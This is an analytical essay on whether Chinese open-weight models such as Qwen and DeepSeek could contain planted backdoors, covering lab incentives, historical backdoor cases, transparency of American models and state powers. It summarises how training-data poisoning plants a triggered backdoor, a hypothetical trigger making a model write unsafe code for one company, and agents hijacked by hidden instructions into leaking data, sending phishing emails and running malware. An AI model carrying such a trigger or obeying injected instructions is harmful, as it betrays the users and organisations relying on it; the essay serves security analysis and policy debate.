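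Having no reason to believe there is a backdoor is also different from having a reason to believe there is none. Stephens makes this distinction in general terms, but it is easy to miss in practice. For example, Gradient Flow concluded from HiddenLayer's clean result on DeepSeek-R1 that Qwen and DeepSeek pose "fundamentally the same" technical challenges as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, although HiddenLayer had not searched the weights for triggers.

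The clean record gives people a reason to believe there is no crude backdoor, one with a common trigger and a conspicuous payload, because many curious testers would probably have exposed it after millions of downloads. For a backdoor like Corvane's, the record shows only that nobody has a reason to believe in one, so someone who began with a 5 percent estimate should still be close to 5 percent.

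## Would a Chinese lab risk its reputation by planting one?

Searches so far reveal little about well-hidden backdoors, so any estimate of their likelihood depends mostly on whether anyone would choose to plant one. Skeptics doubt a Chinese lab would, because it would risk a worldwide business for an advantage it might never get to use.

Their argument compares an expected gain with an expected loss. Let u be the chance that someone uses the backdoor successfully before anyone discovers it, and B the value of that use. Let q be the chance that outsiders discover the backdoor and prove who planted it, and C the loss to the lab if they do. Planting pays only if

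u·B > q·C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that u is 0.2, B is 100 and C is 1,000. The expected gain is 0.2 × 100, or 20. The expected loss is 10 if q is 1 percent and 50 if q is 5 percent, so planting a backdoor is worthwhile only in the first case. The break-even value of q is u·B/C, which is 2 percent here.

The strongest version of the argument holds even if detection methods are poor. A lab whose future depends on trust might put C, its loss if caught, at 10,000, in which case any chance of discovery (q) above 0.2 percent would deter it. Because the lab can't recall weights it has published, q also has to include discovery by methods not yet invented.

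However, q is smaller than the chance of discovery, because outsiders also have to show that the lab acted on purpose. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of finding the backdoor. If they could prove intent in a quarter of those cases, q would be 5 percent. If they could prove it in only one out of twenty, q would be 1 percent, and the lab in the example would gain by planting a backdoor. Nobody has yet proved intent in any of the public cases involving Chinese models.

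A backdoor meant for a future crisis is riskier for the lab, which would have to plant it again in each new release. If each release carried an independent 1 percent risk of exposure, the chance of being exposed at least once over ten releases would be almost 10 percent. The expected loss would be about 96, compared with a gain of 20 from one successful use. Still, a government preparing for a war over Taiwan might value that one use at far more than 100.

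### What a lab would lose

Alibaba probably has more to lose than any other Chinese developer. It claims more than 3 billion downloads of its open models in six months and over 300,000 models built on them, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Hugging Face's statistics show a lower figure of 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, according to Darth Sahara's August article for the Russian site iXBT, *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026). That is still almost five times Google's total and nine times Meta's.

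Alibaba earns nothing from the downloads themselves. It makes its money through its cloud platform, where it offers the models to companies in Southeast Asia, Africa and elsewhere. Its revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53 percent in the September quarter, to 60.97 billion yuan, or about $9 billion (The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*). That was more than a fifth of the group's revenue. Alibaba Cloud does most of its business in China, so a proven backdoor would endanger only part of this revenue, but it would hurt the company's attempt to grow abroad.

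Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have different reasons to publish weights. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases bring them attention, which helps them find investors and staff. They also have too few chips to serve many users while training new models, and anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware reduces the demand on those chips. A developer who loses trust in one open model can often switch to another within days, so a start-up could lose these benefits quickly.

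The monetary value of this goodwill is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes Chinese labs as giving up revenue for openness, in return for trust and worldwide adoption. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues doubted that the labs' plans for making money from open models would work in the long term. A lab that never expects to make money from its open releases would lose less by ruining trust in them.

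The Chinese government would also lose if a backdoor were exposed. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai-based organisation for cooperation on AI, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes open models as China's main contribution to it. Countries that compete with China have built on its models too. Rakuten built Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3, partly with government money, and Singapore built its national model, Sea-Lion, on Alibaba's Qwen. If researchers proved that DeepSeek or Alibaba had planted a trigger, both countries would have to check what their own models had inherited, and other governments would have good reason to choose a different supplier.

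That adoption also makes a backdoor more useful, which skeptics tend to overlook. If twice as many foreign companies use Qwen, a saboteur has more places to attack, even though Alibaba also has more to lose. In the inequality, doubling both B and C leaves the break-even q at 2 percent. Download figures alone therefore don't show that a lab has become less likely to plant a backdoor.

The most valuable targets may be the hardest to reach, which supports the skeptical case. American defence contractors and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to avoid Chinese models, so u is probably low for them, though not zero, because an organisation can run a Chinese model without knowing it. Outsiders learned that Rakuten had used DeepSeek V3 only from the model's configuration files.

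### Could a leaked trigger hurt Chinese companies?

Chinese companies run many of the same models as everyone else. In its results for the September quarter, Alibaba (2026) describes a new Qwen-based product for merchants that connects directly to data from its shopping sites Taobao and Tmall and can manage stores, advertising and customer service. If the underlying model had a backdoor and a foreign spy agency learned the trigger, the agency might be able to use it against Alibaba's own customers.

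A saboteur would worry about harming Chinese companies much more with some triggers than with others. A secret phrase that makes an agent copy files to an outside server would work against anyone who runs the model, including a Chinese bank. The Corvane backdoor, which targets a single shipping company, poses almost no danger to Taobao. Alibaba could use a clean copy internally, but it couldn't give clean copies to every Chinese company that downloads Qwen without many people noticing that the files differed.

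A saboteur who chose a narrow trigger to protect Chinese users could not attack victims nobody had thought of when the model was trained. The risk to Chinese companies therefore makes a general-purpose backdoor less attractive, but it is a weak reason to rule out one aimed at a particular organisation.

### Who decides, and who pays?

The inequality assumes that whoever decides to plant the backdoor also bears the loss, but that may not be true if the state gives the order. Suppose an intelligence agency values the backdoor at the same 100 but cares about only 300 of the lab's 1,000 in losses. At a q of 5 percent, the agency's expected loss would be 15 against a gain of 20, so it would go ahead with a plan the lab would reject.

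The Chinese state has shown that it will override a technology company's commercial interests. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI-agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. ChinaTalk recounts that Chinese officials reviewed the sale on security grounds and the companies had to reverse it. Webster is certain that the government could also stop labs from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means".

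Labs also respond to the government before they have to. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker hacking skills after the government proposed a draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The labs may have had their own safety reasons, since American companies restrict such skills too, and a request to make a model less dangerous is far easier to accept than a request to sabotage customers. But the episode shows that Chinese labs will change what goes into a model's training when they know what officials want.

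The state still has reasons not to plant a backdoor. It would have to consider the damage to every Chinese lab, including innocent ones, whereas a guilty lab could ignore its competitors' losses. Webster suggests that a cyber disaster involving a Chinese model could harm China's reputation abroad, and compares the likely recriminations with those over the Covid pandemic. The Wire China (2026) quotes Xi Jinping's July call to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Secretly planting backdoors in open-source models would undermine a policy he has publicly endorsed.

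How much the risk to a lab's reputation would deter a backdoor depends on who inside the government decides. Officials who promote Chinese AI abroad might consider planting one absurd, while an intelligence officer who wants access to one shipping company might never ask them. There is no public evidence of how Chinese agencies would settle such a disagreement.

An employee with access to the training data might also plant a backdoor alone, perhaps for money or under threat. That person would risk a job and probably prison, but wouldn't be deterred by the possible loss of Alibaba's cloud revenue. The lab would share its customers' interest in preventing this, so it would have good reason to check its data and limit who can change it. If it discovered the backdoor after release, however, fear for its reputation would give it a reason to hide the problem. It could quietly publish a new version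 and let the old one fall out of use without telling anyone why.

### How a lab could lower its own risk

The lab's best protection against blame is a backdoor that looks like a mistake. When Cohere reported that Qwen had tried to upload a file to Beijing, outside researchers mostly blamed messy training. That was reasonable on the evidence, but a lab that had done it deliberately could have hoped for the same response. But to look like an accident, a backdoor has to be broad or unreliable, which lowers u as well as q.

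A lab could also wait to plant a backdoor until people trust its releases. Even if DeepSeek-R1 is clean, a model that DeepSeek publishes two years later might not be, and companies that update automatically might adopt it with little testing. In one respect, waiting is riskier for the lab than starting with a backdoor, because investigators could compare the new weights with the earlier, clean ones.

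A lab could also keep its public weights clean and sabotage a version adapted for one customer. If a foreign bank paid Alibaba Cloud to adapt Qwen to its records, the thousands of people studying the public Qwen would never see the bank's copy. Discovery would be less likely, but if the bank did find a backdoor, Alibaba would have more trouble blaming someone else. Skeptics can reply that this danger has little to do with open weights, and that the bank could avoid it by downloading the public model and adapting it itself.

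### What happened to Crypto AG, Juniper and Huawei?

Companies and governments have taken this risk before with other products. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it, and for decades they had it sell many customers machines whose codes they could break. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed the full story in February 2020, drawing on the agencies' own histories of the operation.

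The revelations took fifty years to come out, although suspicion arose much earlier. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun described American involvement. Several governments suspended their contracts after the arrest, but Iran soon started buying again. The company stayed in business until its owners broke it up in 2018. After the revelations, Switzerland restricted exports by the firm that had bought much of Crypto AG's business, and the firm laid off most of its staff.

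Crypto AG's reputation for Swiss neutrality made the operation possible rather than deterring its owners, because governments that would never have bought encryption from the CIA bought it from a Swiss company. The owners were spy agencies that cared more about intelligence than sales, so this is an extreme case of the state deciding while the company takes the risk. It also shows that customers who have suspicions but no proof may stay with a supplier for years.

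In 2008 the American company Juniper Networks added Dual_EC, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs, to its NetScreen firewalls, which protect corporate and government networks. Dual_EC uses two fixed constants, and two Microsoft researchers had shown in 2007 that whoever chose them might be able to predict the numbers. Juniper had chosen one of the constants itself and meant to scramble the output with a second generator, but a coding error prevented this.

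In 2012 intruders changed the Dual_EC constant in Juniper's code to one of their own, which could have let them decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper found the change more than three years later and announced it in December 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had made some contracts conditional on Juniper's use of Dual_EC, and that investigators had linked the intruders to the Chinese government.

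Juniper lost very little. Its revenue rose slightly in 2016, to about $5 billion, and customers mostly treated it as the victim of a break-in. This counts against the deterrence argument, because people could see the altered code and still had no proof of who had changed it, or of why Juniper had adopted a suspect method at all. But the intruders' change supports the skeptics' point about leaked triggers, because whoever wanted Dual_EC in American firewalls had left a weakness that an opponent could take over by replacing one number.

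Huawei's experience was almost the reverse. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms company opened and funded a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared British staff could examine its source code. A board chaired by British cybersecurity officials later oversaw the centre's work, and in March 2019 it reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software. One product contained 70 full copies of an encryption library, in four versions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference.

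The British centre never reported finding a planted backdoor. Even so, in July 2020 the government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and British officials doubted they could assess the replacements. Huawei's revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, largely because of the sanctions and the sale of its Honor phone brand.

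Huawei thus lost a major market without anyone publicly proving sabotage. If Alibaba expects the same treatment even if it is honest, it has less to lose from being caught, so deterrence is weaker. Suppose bans and suspicion would wipe out 400 of the 1,000 in the earlier example even if the lab were honest. C is then 600, and the break-even q rises from 2 to 3.3 percent. The American order against DeepSeek is a step in this direction, since DHS issued it without announcing evidence of a planted trigger.

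These three cases are a poor basis for estimating q. People can study only the backdoors that somebody found, so the average time to discovery must be longer than these examples suggest. Crypto AG and Juniper also sold products that outsiders couldn't freely copy and examine, unlike open weights. But the cases show that a company can survive suspicion for decades and that an innocent explanation can protect its sales.

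### Did Qwen lose users after October 2026?

Cohere's report might have shown how customers react to a suspicion about a Chinese model, but nobody seems to have published figures comparing Qwen's downloads before and after 26 October.

The baseline is Qwen's share of tracked language-model downloads on Hugging Face, which The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) puts at 51 percent in September 2026, up from 29 percent a year earlier. The figure deserves some caution because a language model writes the site's articles, although the underlying numbers come from Hugging Face. Of those Qwen downloads, 38 percent were of copies and adaptations that other people had uploaded. Some people who downloaded these may not have noticed that a report about Alibaba concerned them.

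The later evidence is indirect. On 16 November, The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* still called Qwen the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, but Qwen could easily keep a lead that large through a few weeks of weak downloads. Alibaba's latest financial results only run to 30 September, before Cohere published anything. Alibaba's shares had fallen about 40 percent over the year by 19 November, which The Straits Times attributed to weak consumer demand in China and heavy spending on AI.

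Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many AI models, suggest that official suspicion of DeepSeek did not deter the service's users. Use of the Chinese models in its ranking rose 49 percent in the week of 23–29 November, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026). A DeepSeek model came first for the sixth week in a row, a run that began in the week DHS published its order. But etnet names no Qwen model in the ranking, and the figures count requests to hosted models, not downloads. OpenRouter's customers may also care more about price than government agencies or banks do.

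Even a clear drop in Qwen downloads would be hard to interpret. The DHS order became public a week before Cohere's report, and three weeks after the report Alibaba launched a flagship model that was not available for download. Steady downloads would be ambiguous too, because Cohere had found odd behaviour of unknown origin, and users who ignored that might still abandon Qwen if somebody proved sabotage.

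### Does a lab that closes its models have less to lose?

The deterrence argument assumes that Chinese labs want to keep publishing their best models, which is becoming less certain. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November 2026 and kept its weights private (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Developers can use it only through Alibaba's own services.

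This may not be permanent. Alibaba also withheld the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model earlier in 2026, then returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8 and asked outside companies that host the model for a share of their revenue. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely withheld the Qwen 3.6 model for commercial reasons, because it has the computers to serve customers itself and wants to sell them other cloud services. Alibaba says it will soon release smaller Qwen4 models openly.

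The government may also be pushing in this direction. On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). As ChinaTalk reads the draft, companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, about five times as many as for the largest Chinese models so far;
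- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's ten best on some measure, such as performance, safety or amount of use.

Qwen4-Max exceeds the second limit. The draft exempts weights that are already public, and officials promise simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, so the rule would not necessarily end open releases. Neither Alibaba's timing nor the size of its model proves that the draft caused it to withhold the weights.

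The draft could still give the state more influence over large models before they leave China. While the ministries prepare the final rule, companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies and state who will receive them and for what purpose. The ministries say they want to prevent misuse, and the proposal does not mention altering models. But a lab that needs a licence for each major release would find it harder to refuse an unofficial request from the same government.

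Closing a model changes both the chance of exposure (q) and the size of the loss (C). If a backdoor were found, Alibaba would have less goodwill to lose among developers who can no longer download its best models, but more paying customers to lose because more of them would depend on its servers. The effect on q is probably larger, because outsiders can't examine the weights. If closing a model lowers C from 1,000 to 700 and q from 5 percent to 1 percent, the expected loss falls from 50 to 7, too little to deter a lab that expects to gain 20 from a backdoor. If only C fell, the expected loss would be 35, which would still deter that lab.

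A lab that plans to stop publishing weights altogether would also have less reason to protect trust in its future open releases, so its last open model would be the most tempting place for a backdoor. Alibaba doesn't seem to be in that position, since it has promised smaller Qwen4 models. And if somebody found a trigger in one of its older open models, the companies now paying to use Qwen4-Max would hear about it too.

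## Are closed American models any easier to verify?

By keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max private, Alibaba did what OpenAI and Anthropic do with their flagship models. Skeptics find it odd that people call Qwen unverifiable while they paste their source code into ChatGPT or Claude, whose weights nobody outside the companies can inspect at all. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No outsider can check how a developer trained its model, whether that is a Chinese open-weight model or a closed American one.
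2. People who are equally ignorant about two models should be equally suspicious of both.
3. It is therefore unjustified to single out the Chinese models.

In *Open Source AI Is Back*, an article for the venture capital firm Forgepoint, Park and Shih (2026) write that "we don't know what's in any LLM, regardless of provenance". But they still think Western models are probably the better choice for highly sensitive work.

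### What American developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they publish. It was still the latest edition in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). It covers models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the share of questions in each of five areas on which a company disclosed enough to earn a point.

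| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired training data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| What the training data contains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0% |

The Chinese companies disclose more about the model itself, and the American ones more about safeguards and monitoring. DeepSeek and Alibaba each scored 20 percent on the contents of their training data. That is one point out of five, and they got it for stating how much data they used. Knowing the amount wouldn't help anyone find a few hundred poisoned projects about Corvane Marine.

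The scores also depend on how much a company cooperated. OpenAI and Google prepared their own reports for the Index, while Wan and colleagues had to compile the answers for Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba from public documents. The Index measures what a company publishes, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the information is true.

Secrecy about training data is partly a choice. IBM earned every available point for disclosing its training data and the rest of the process of building its Granite model. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage other companies from describing their data. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) summarises a Stanford survey which found that most developers don't release their training code either, and that the most common kind of release in 2025 was access only through the developer's servers.

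### Can an honest developer ship a backdoor?

An American developer with good intentions could still release a model with a backdoor, because models learn from text that strangers wrote. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much malicious text it takes to create a backdoor. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, produced the figure of 250 documents that Fedasiuk cites.

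The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random word fragments. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

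Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained finished models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. They poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed OpenAI model, through the service that lets customers adapt their own copy. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed.

The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could plant the Corvane backdoor in a current flagship model. Its payload was gibberish, which is much simpler than subtly unsafe code. Anthropic cautions that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched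 the model from English to German. An attacker would also have to get the poisoned pages into the developer's training data.

Anthropic thinks publishing such results helps defenders more than attackers, since an attacker has to write the poisoned text before the developer inspects its training data and the finished model. But only the developer can inspect the training data, so customers of Anthropic or Alibaba have to trust that the company did.

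A model may also be poisoned after it has been trained on web text. Park and Shih point out that American labs buy training examples from workers on online platforms, often with little vetting, and that a foreign government could have its own people sign up. They stress that nobody has shown this happening.

This evidence is a reason to worry about American models too, but it doesn't show that the risks are equal. Outsiders can try to poison either country's models. A Chinese lab might also plant a trigger on its government's orders, so the difference in risk depends on how much more or less likely that is than an American lab doing the same for its own government.

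### What happened to Grok in May 2025?

The operator of a closed model can change its behaviour without changing the weights, by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

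In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m., directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

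People noticed this change quickly because Grok's answers were so bizarre. They would have been far less likely to notice an instruction to write unsafe database lookups for one shipping company. The public learned the cause only because xAI announced it. The company began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This is better than keeping them secret, but readers can't confirm that xAI's servers use the published prompts.

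An employee of Alibaba Cloud, or of any other company that hosts Qwen, could do the same to that model, so this isn't specific to American companies.

### What a downloaded copy offers

A company that runs Qwen on its own machines avoids that risk. It writes its own system prompt, and it can check the model file's fingerprint to confirm that today's model is the one it tested last month. The provider of a closed model may offer a version that it promises not to change, but the customer has no file to check.

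More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, defended open weights in a July 2026 letter. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the companies argued that open models increase transparency and let people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

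The letter is right that outsiders can find more in weights they can download, but a closed provider has an advantage in making repairs. If Anthropic discovered a poisoned trigger in Claude, it could replace the model for every customer within hours. Alibaba could respond to the same discovery in Qwen by publishing a clean version, but people would go on running old copies for years.

### Does equal ignorance call for equal suspicion?

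The earlier formula for a failed search shows why the second premise is wrong. If nobody has run a test that could find a backdoor in either model, neither estimate should change. Someone who started with 5 percent for a Chinese model and 1 percent for an American one should keep those estimates. Knowing equally little about how the two companies trained their models is no reason to move the estimates closer together.

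Outsiders can search open weights, which can justify narrowing the gap a little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives a closed model that nobody can search a 5 percent chance of having a backdoor. If scrutiny of an open model had a 10 percent chance of exposing a backdoor if one existed, and found nothing, an initial estimate of about 5.5 percent would fall to 5. If scrutiny had a 50 percent chance, an initial estimate of about 9.5 percent would fall to 5. The 10 percent case is probably more realistic for a well-hidden trigger, so openness makes up for only a small difference in initial suspicion.

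That initial suspicion has to come from somewhere other than the weights. A buyer can ask whether a government wants access to its systems, whether that government could make the developer help, and how likely anyone would be to find out.

### What can each government order?

China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist the intelligence agencies and keep that help secret. American agencies also have strong secret powers, mainly over data. Since 2008 they have used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to make communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A special court reviews the program's rules every year, largely in secret. Companies that run AI chatbots could probably receive such orders too.

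An American company can fight an order, though not always in public. Yahoo challenged demands under an earlier version of this law and lost in 2008, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Most of the case file stayed secret until 2014.

Forcing a company to sabotage its own product is harder. In 2016 the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple publicly refused and contested the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. It is difficult to imagine Alibaba publicly fighting a similar order from China's Ministry of State Security and winning.

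American agencies have nevertheless tampered with products when they could do it secretly, as the CIA did through its ownership of Crypto AG. Documents leaked by former National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden describe agency staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installing surveillance tools in it. In 2008, Congress also protected phone companies from lawsuits over their help with warrantless wiretapping, so a company may face few consequences for cooperating even with an illegal request.

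The two countries therefore differ less in motive than in how well a company can resist the government. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) says it is probably impossible to establish how financially independent the Chinese labs are of the state. He thinks Western economies may not be entirely different, but are much more transparent. Artzi, a professor at Cornell, discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind.

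### Courts and contracts

Courts can give plaintiffs access to training data that companies hide from the public. After the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, the newspaper's experts searched OpenAI's training data on computers that the company provided. Authors who sued Anthropic showed that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion.

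These cases show that the first premise is slightly too strong for American developers, because some outsiders have looked at what went into their models. But those outsiders were searching for copyrighted text, and someone looking for the Corvane examples would first need enough evidence of a backdoor to bring a lawsuit. A foreign court would have more trouble getting this data from a Chinese developer, because Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial authorities without the government's permission.

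A customer of a closed American model also has a contract with a company it can sue. Artzi sees value in having a liable party to turn to when a model breaks into one's systems, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's agents attacked it. People who download open weights, whether OpenAI's or Alibaba's, usually accept a licence that disclaims liability. The contract is therefore a reason to prefer a paid service to a free download, but little reason to prefer an American developer.

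### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside examiners could make closed models easier to trust. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to letting them in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

An evaluator with full access could read the training data, compare it with what the company claims to have used, and run scanners on the weights. That would be a far better check on a closed model than anything its customers can do. The value of this check depends on what each company lets evaluators see and whether they look for planted triggers. Evaluators mostly test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and a model with the Corvane backdoor could pass all of those tests.

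Both promises are also voluntary. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were weakening their previous safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). No company it reviewed scored above a C+.

State laws are making some disclosure mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to what extent outside evaluators took part. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's requirement for independent audits. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents from 1 January 2027.

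Neither law is designed to find planted triggers. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which excludes the theft of a customer table. The law also applies only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The largest Chinese models so far have needed about a fifth of that, by the ChinaTalk estimate mentioned earlier, so the law mostly produces information about American models.

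A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. A developer could accurately list "synthetic coding projects" in that summary without disclosing that some of them train the model to act against one customer.

### Does the answer change with the buyer?

An American defence contractor has a strong case for preferring an American model. Its own government has little reason to sabotage its code, Chinese intelligence would like to read its files, and American courts have jurisdiction over the model's developer.

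If Corvane Marine were a shipping company in Hamburg, both governments would be foreign, and both might want its customer records. American surveillance law specifically allows the government to target non-Americans outside the United States, which would include Corvane's staff. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to American companies, partly because Europeans had no adequate way to challenge that surveillance in court.

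But Germany is an American ally, and a German firm can more easily enforce its rights against OpenAI or Google than against DeepSeek. Corvane could reasonably trust American developers more, though by a smaller margin than the defence contractor does. If its main concern is keeping its records from any foreign government, running a downloaded model offline might be better than sending them to a closed American service. That would protect its prompts from surveillance, but it would not protect Corvane from a backdoor in the code the model writes.

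India's finance ministry treated American and Chinese services alike in January 2025, when it told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices because either could endanger confidential data. An Indian company has more reason to distinguish between the two countries when the concern is hidden triggers. Soldiers from both India and China died on their disputed border in 2020, and that dispute gives Chinese intelligence a stronger motive to get into Indian networks. But an Indian firm that competes with an American one for defence contracts might worry about both.

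A buyer in China is more likely to suspect American technology. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in a chip it sold there, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulators published no proof, just as American officials have published none about DeepSeek's weights. A Chinese bank could reasonably prefer Qwen to an American model for the same reasons that lead an American bank to prefer the American model.

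An American who says Chinese models are riskier and a Chinese official who says the reverse can therefore both be right about the risk to their own country, but neither has shown that the other country's models contain backdoors.

### American open-weight models

Qwen and Claude differ both in who can examine them and in which government has power over the developer, so comparing them doesn't separate the two issues. American open-weight models offer a better comparison. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all publish some, as CBS News notes. A company can download one, inspect it, keep it unchanged and run it offline, as it could with Qwen, but the developer answers to American courts and agencies.

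For a buyer in the United States, this undermines the symmetry argument, because someone worried about Chinese influence can avoid it and still use open weights. The main drawback is lower quality, since the best open models are Chinese and have been for some time, according to Park and Shih.

Some companies choose versions of DeepSeek's models that an American firm has retrained. In Interconnects, Lambert mentions that people often consider such versions, including Perplexity's R1 1776, "good enough". Retraining can remove some of the censorship and gives the customer an American supplier, but it doesn't reveal how DeepSeek trained the original, and a trigger like Corvane's could survive the process.

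American open-weight models don't solve the verification problem either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases from various countries and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outside that sample, however, a Swiss public consortium has published a model's weights, data and training code, and the makers of OLMo, the model family Lambert works on, publish their training data.

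With the training data, outsiders could train their own version of the model, which they can't do with Qwen or Claude. A dishonest developer could leave the Corvane projects out of the published data, but a new model trained on that data would then lack the backdoor, and outsiders could use it as the clean version that some detection methods need. IBM told Wan and colleagues that it spent about $2 million on the final main training run for its 8-billion-weight Granite model and another $2 million on post-training, including experiments. A government could easily afford to repeat that for one small model, though a flagship model would cost far more.

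The symmetry argument is a good reply to someone whose only objection to Qwen is that nobody can verify it. That person should ask OpenAI and Anthropic for the same evidence they want from Alibaba and, if those companies refuse, should trust their models no more than Qwen. But the argument offers no reassurance about Qwen itself, because being unable to verify American models doesn't make Qwen any safer.

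## Are other security risks of these models larger than a planted trigger?

A company that can't verify any model still has to decide which dangers to guard against first. Skeptics argue that talk of planted triggers distracts from more likely harms, some of which researchers have already seen.

The complaint isn't quite fair to officials. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published five findings. Four concern adoption, price, copying from American models and Beijing's strategy, and the fifth is only partly about hidden behaviour. The DHS order against DeepSeek was mostly about data. The complaint applies better to a company that rejects Qwen because it fears a trigger but gives an American agent its passwords and unrestricted internet access.

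### Hijacked agents

Suppose Corvane Marine uses an agent to process its email, and a stranger sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to forward the customer table. If the agent complies, the stranger gets the same data that the planted database lookup would have exposed, without tampering with the model's training.

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated office, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

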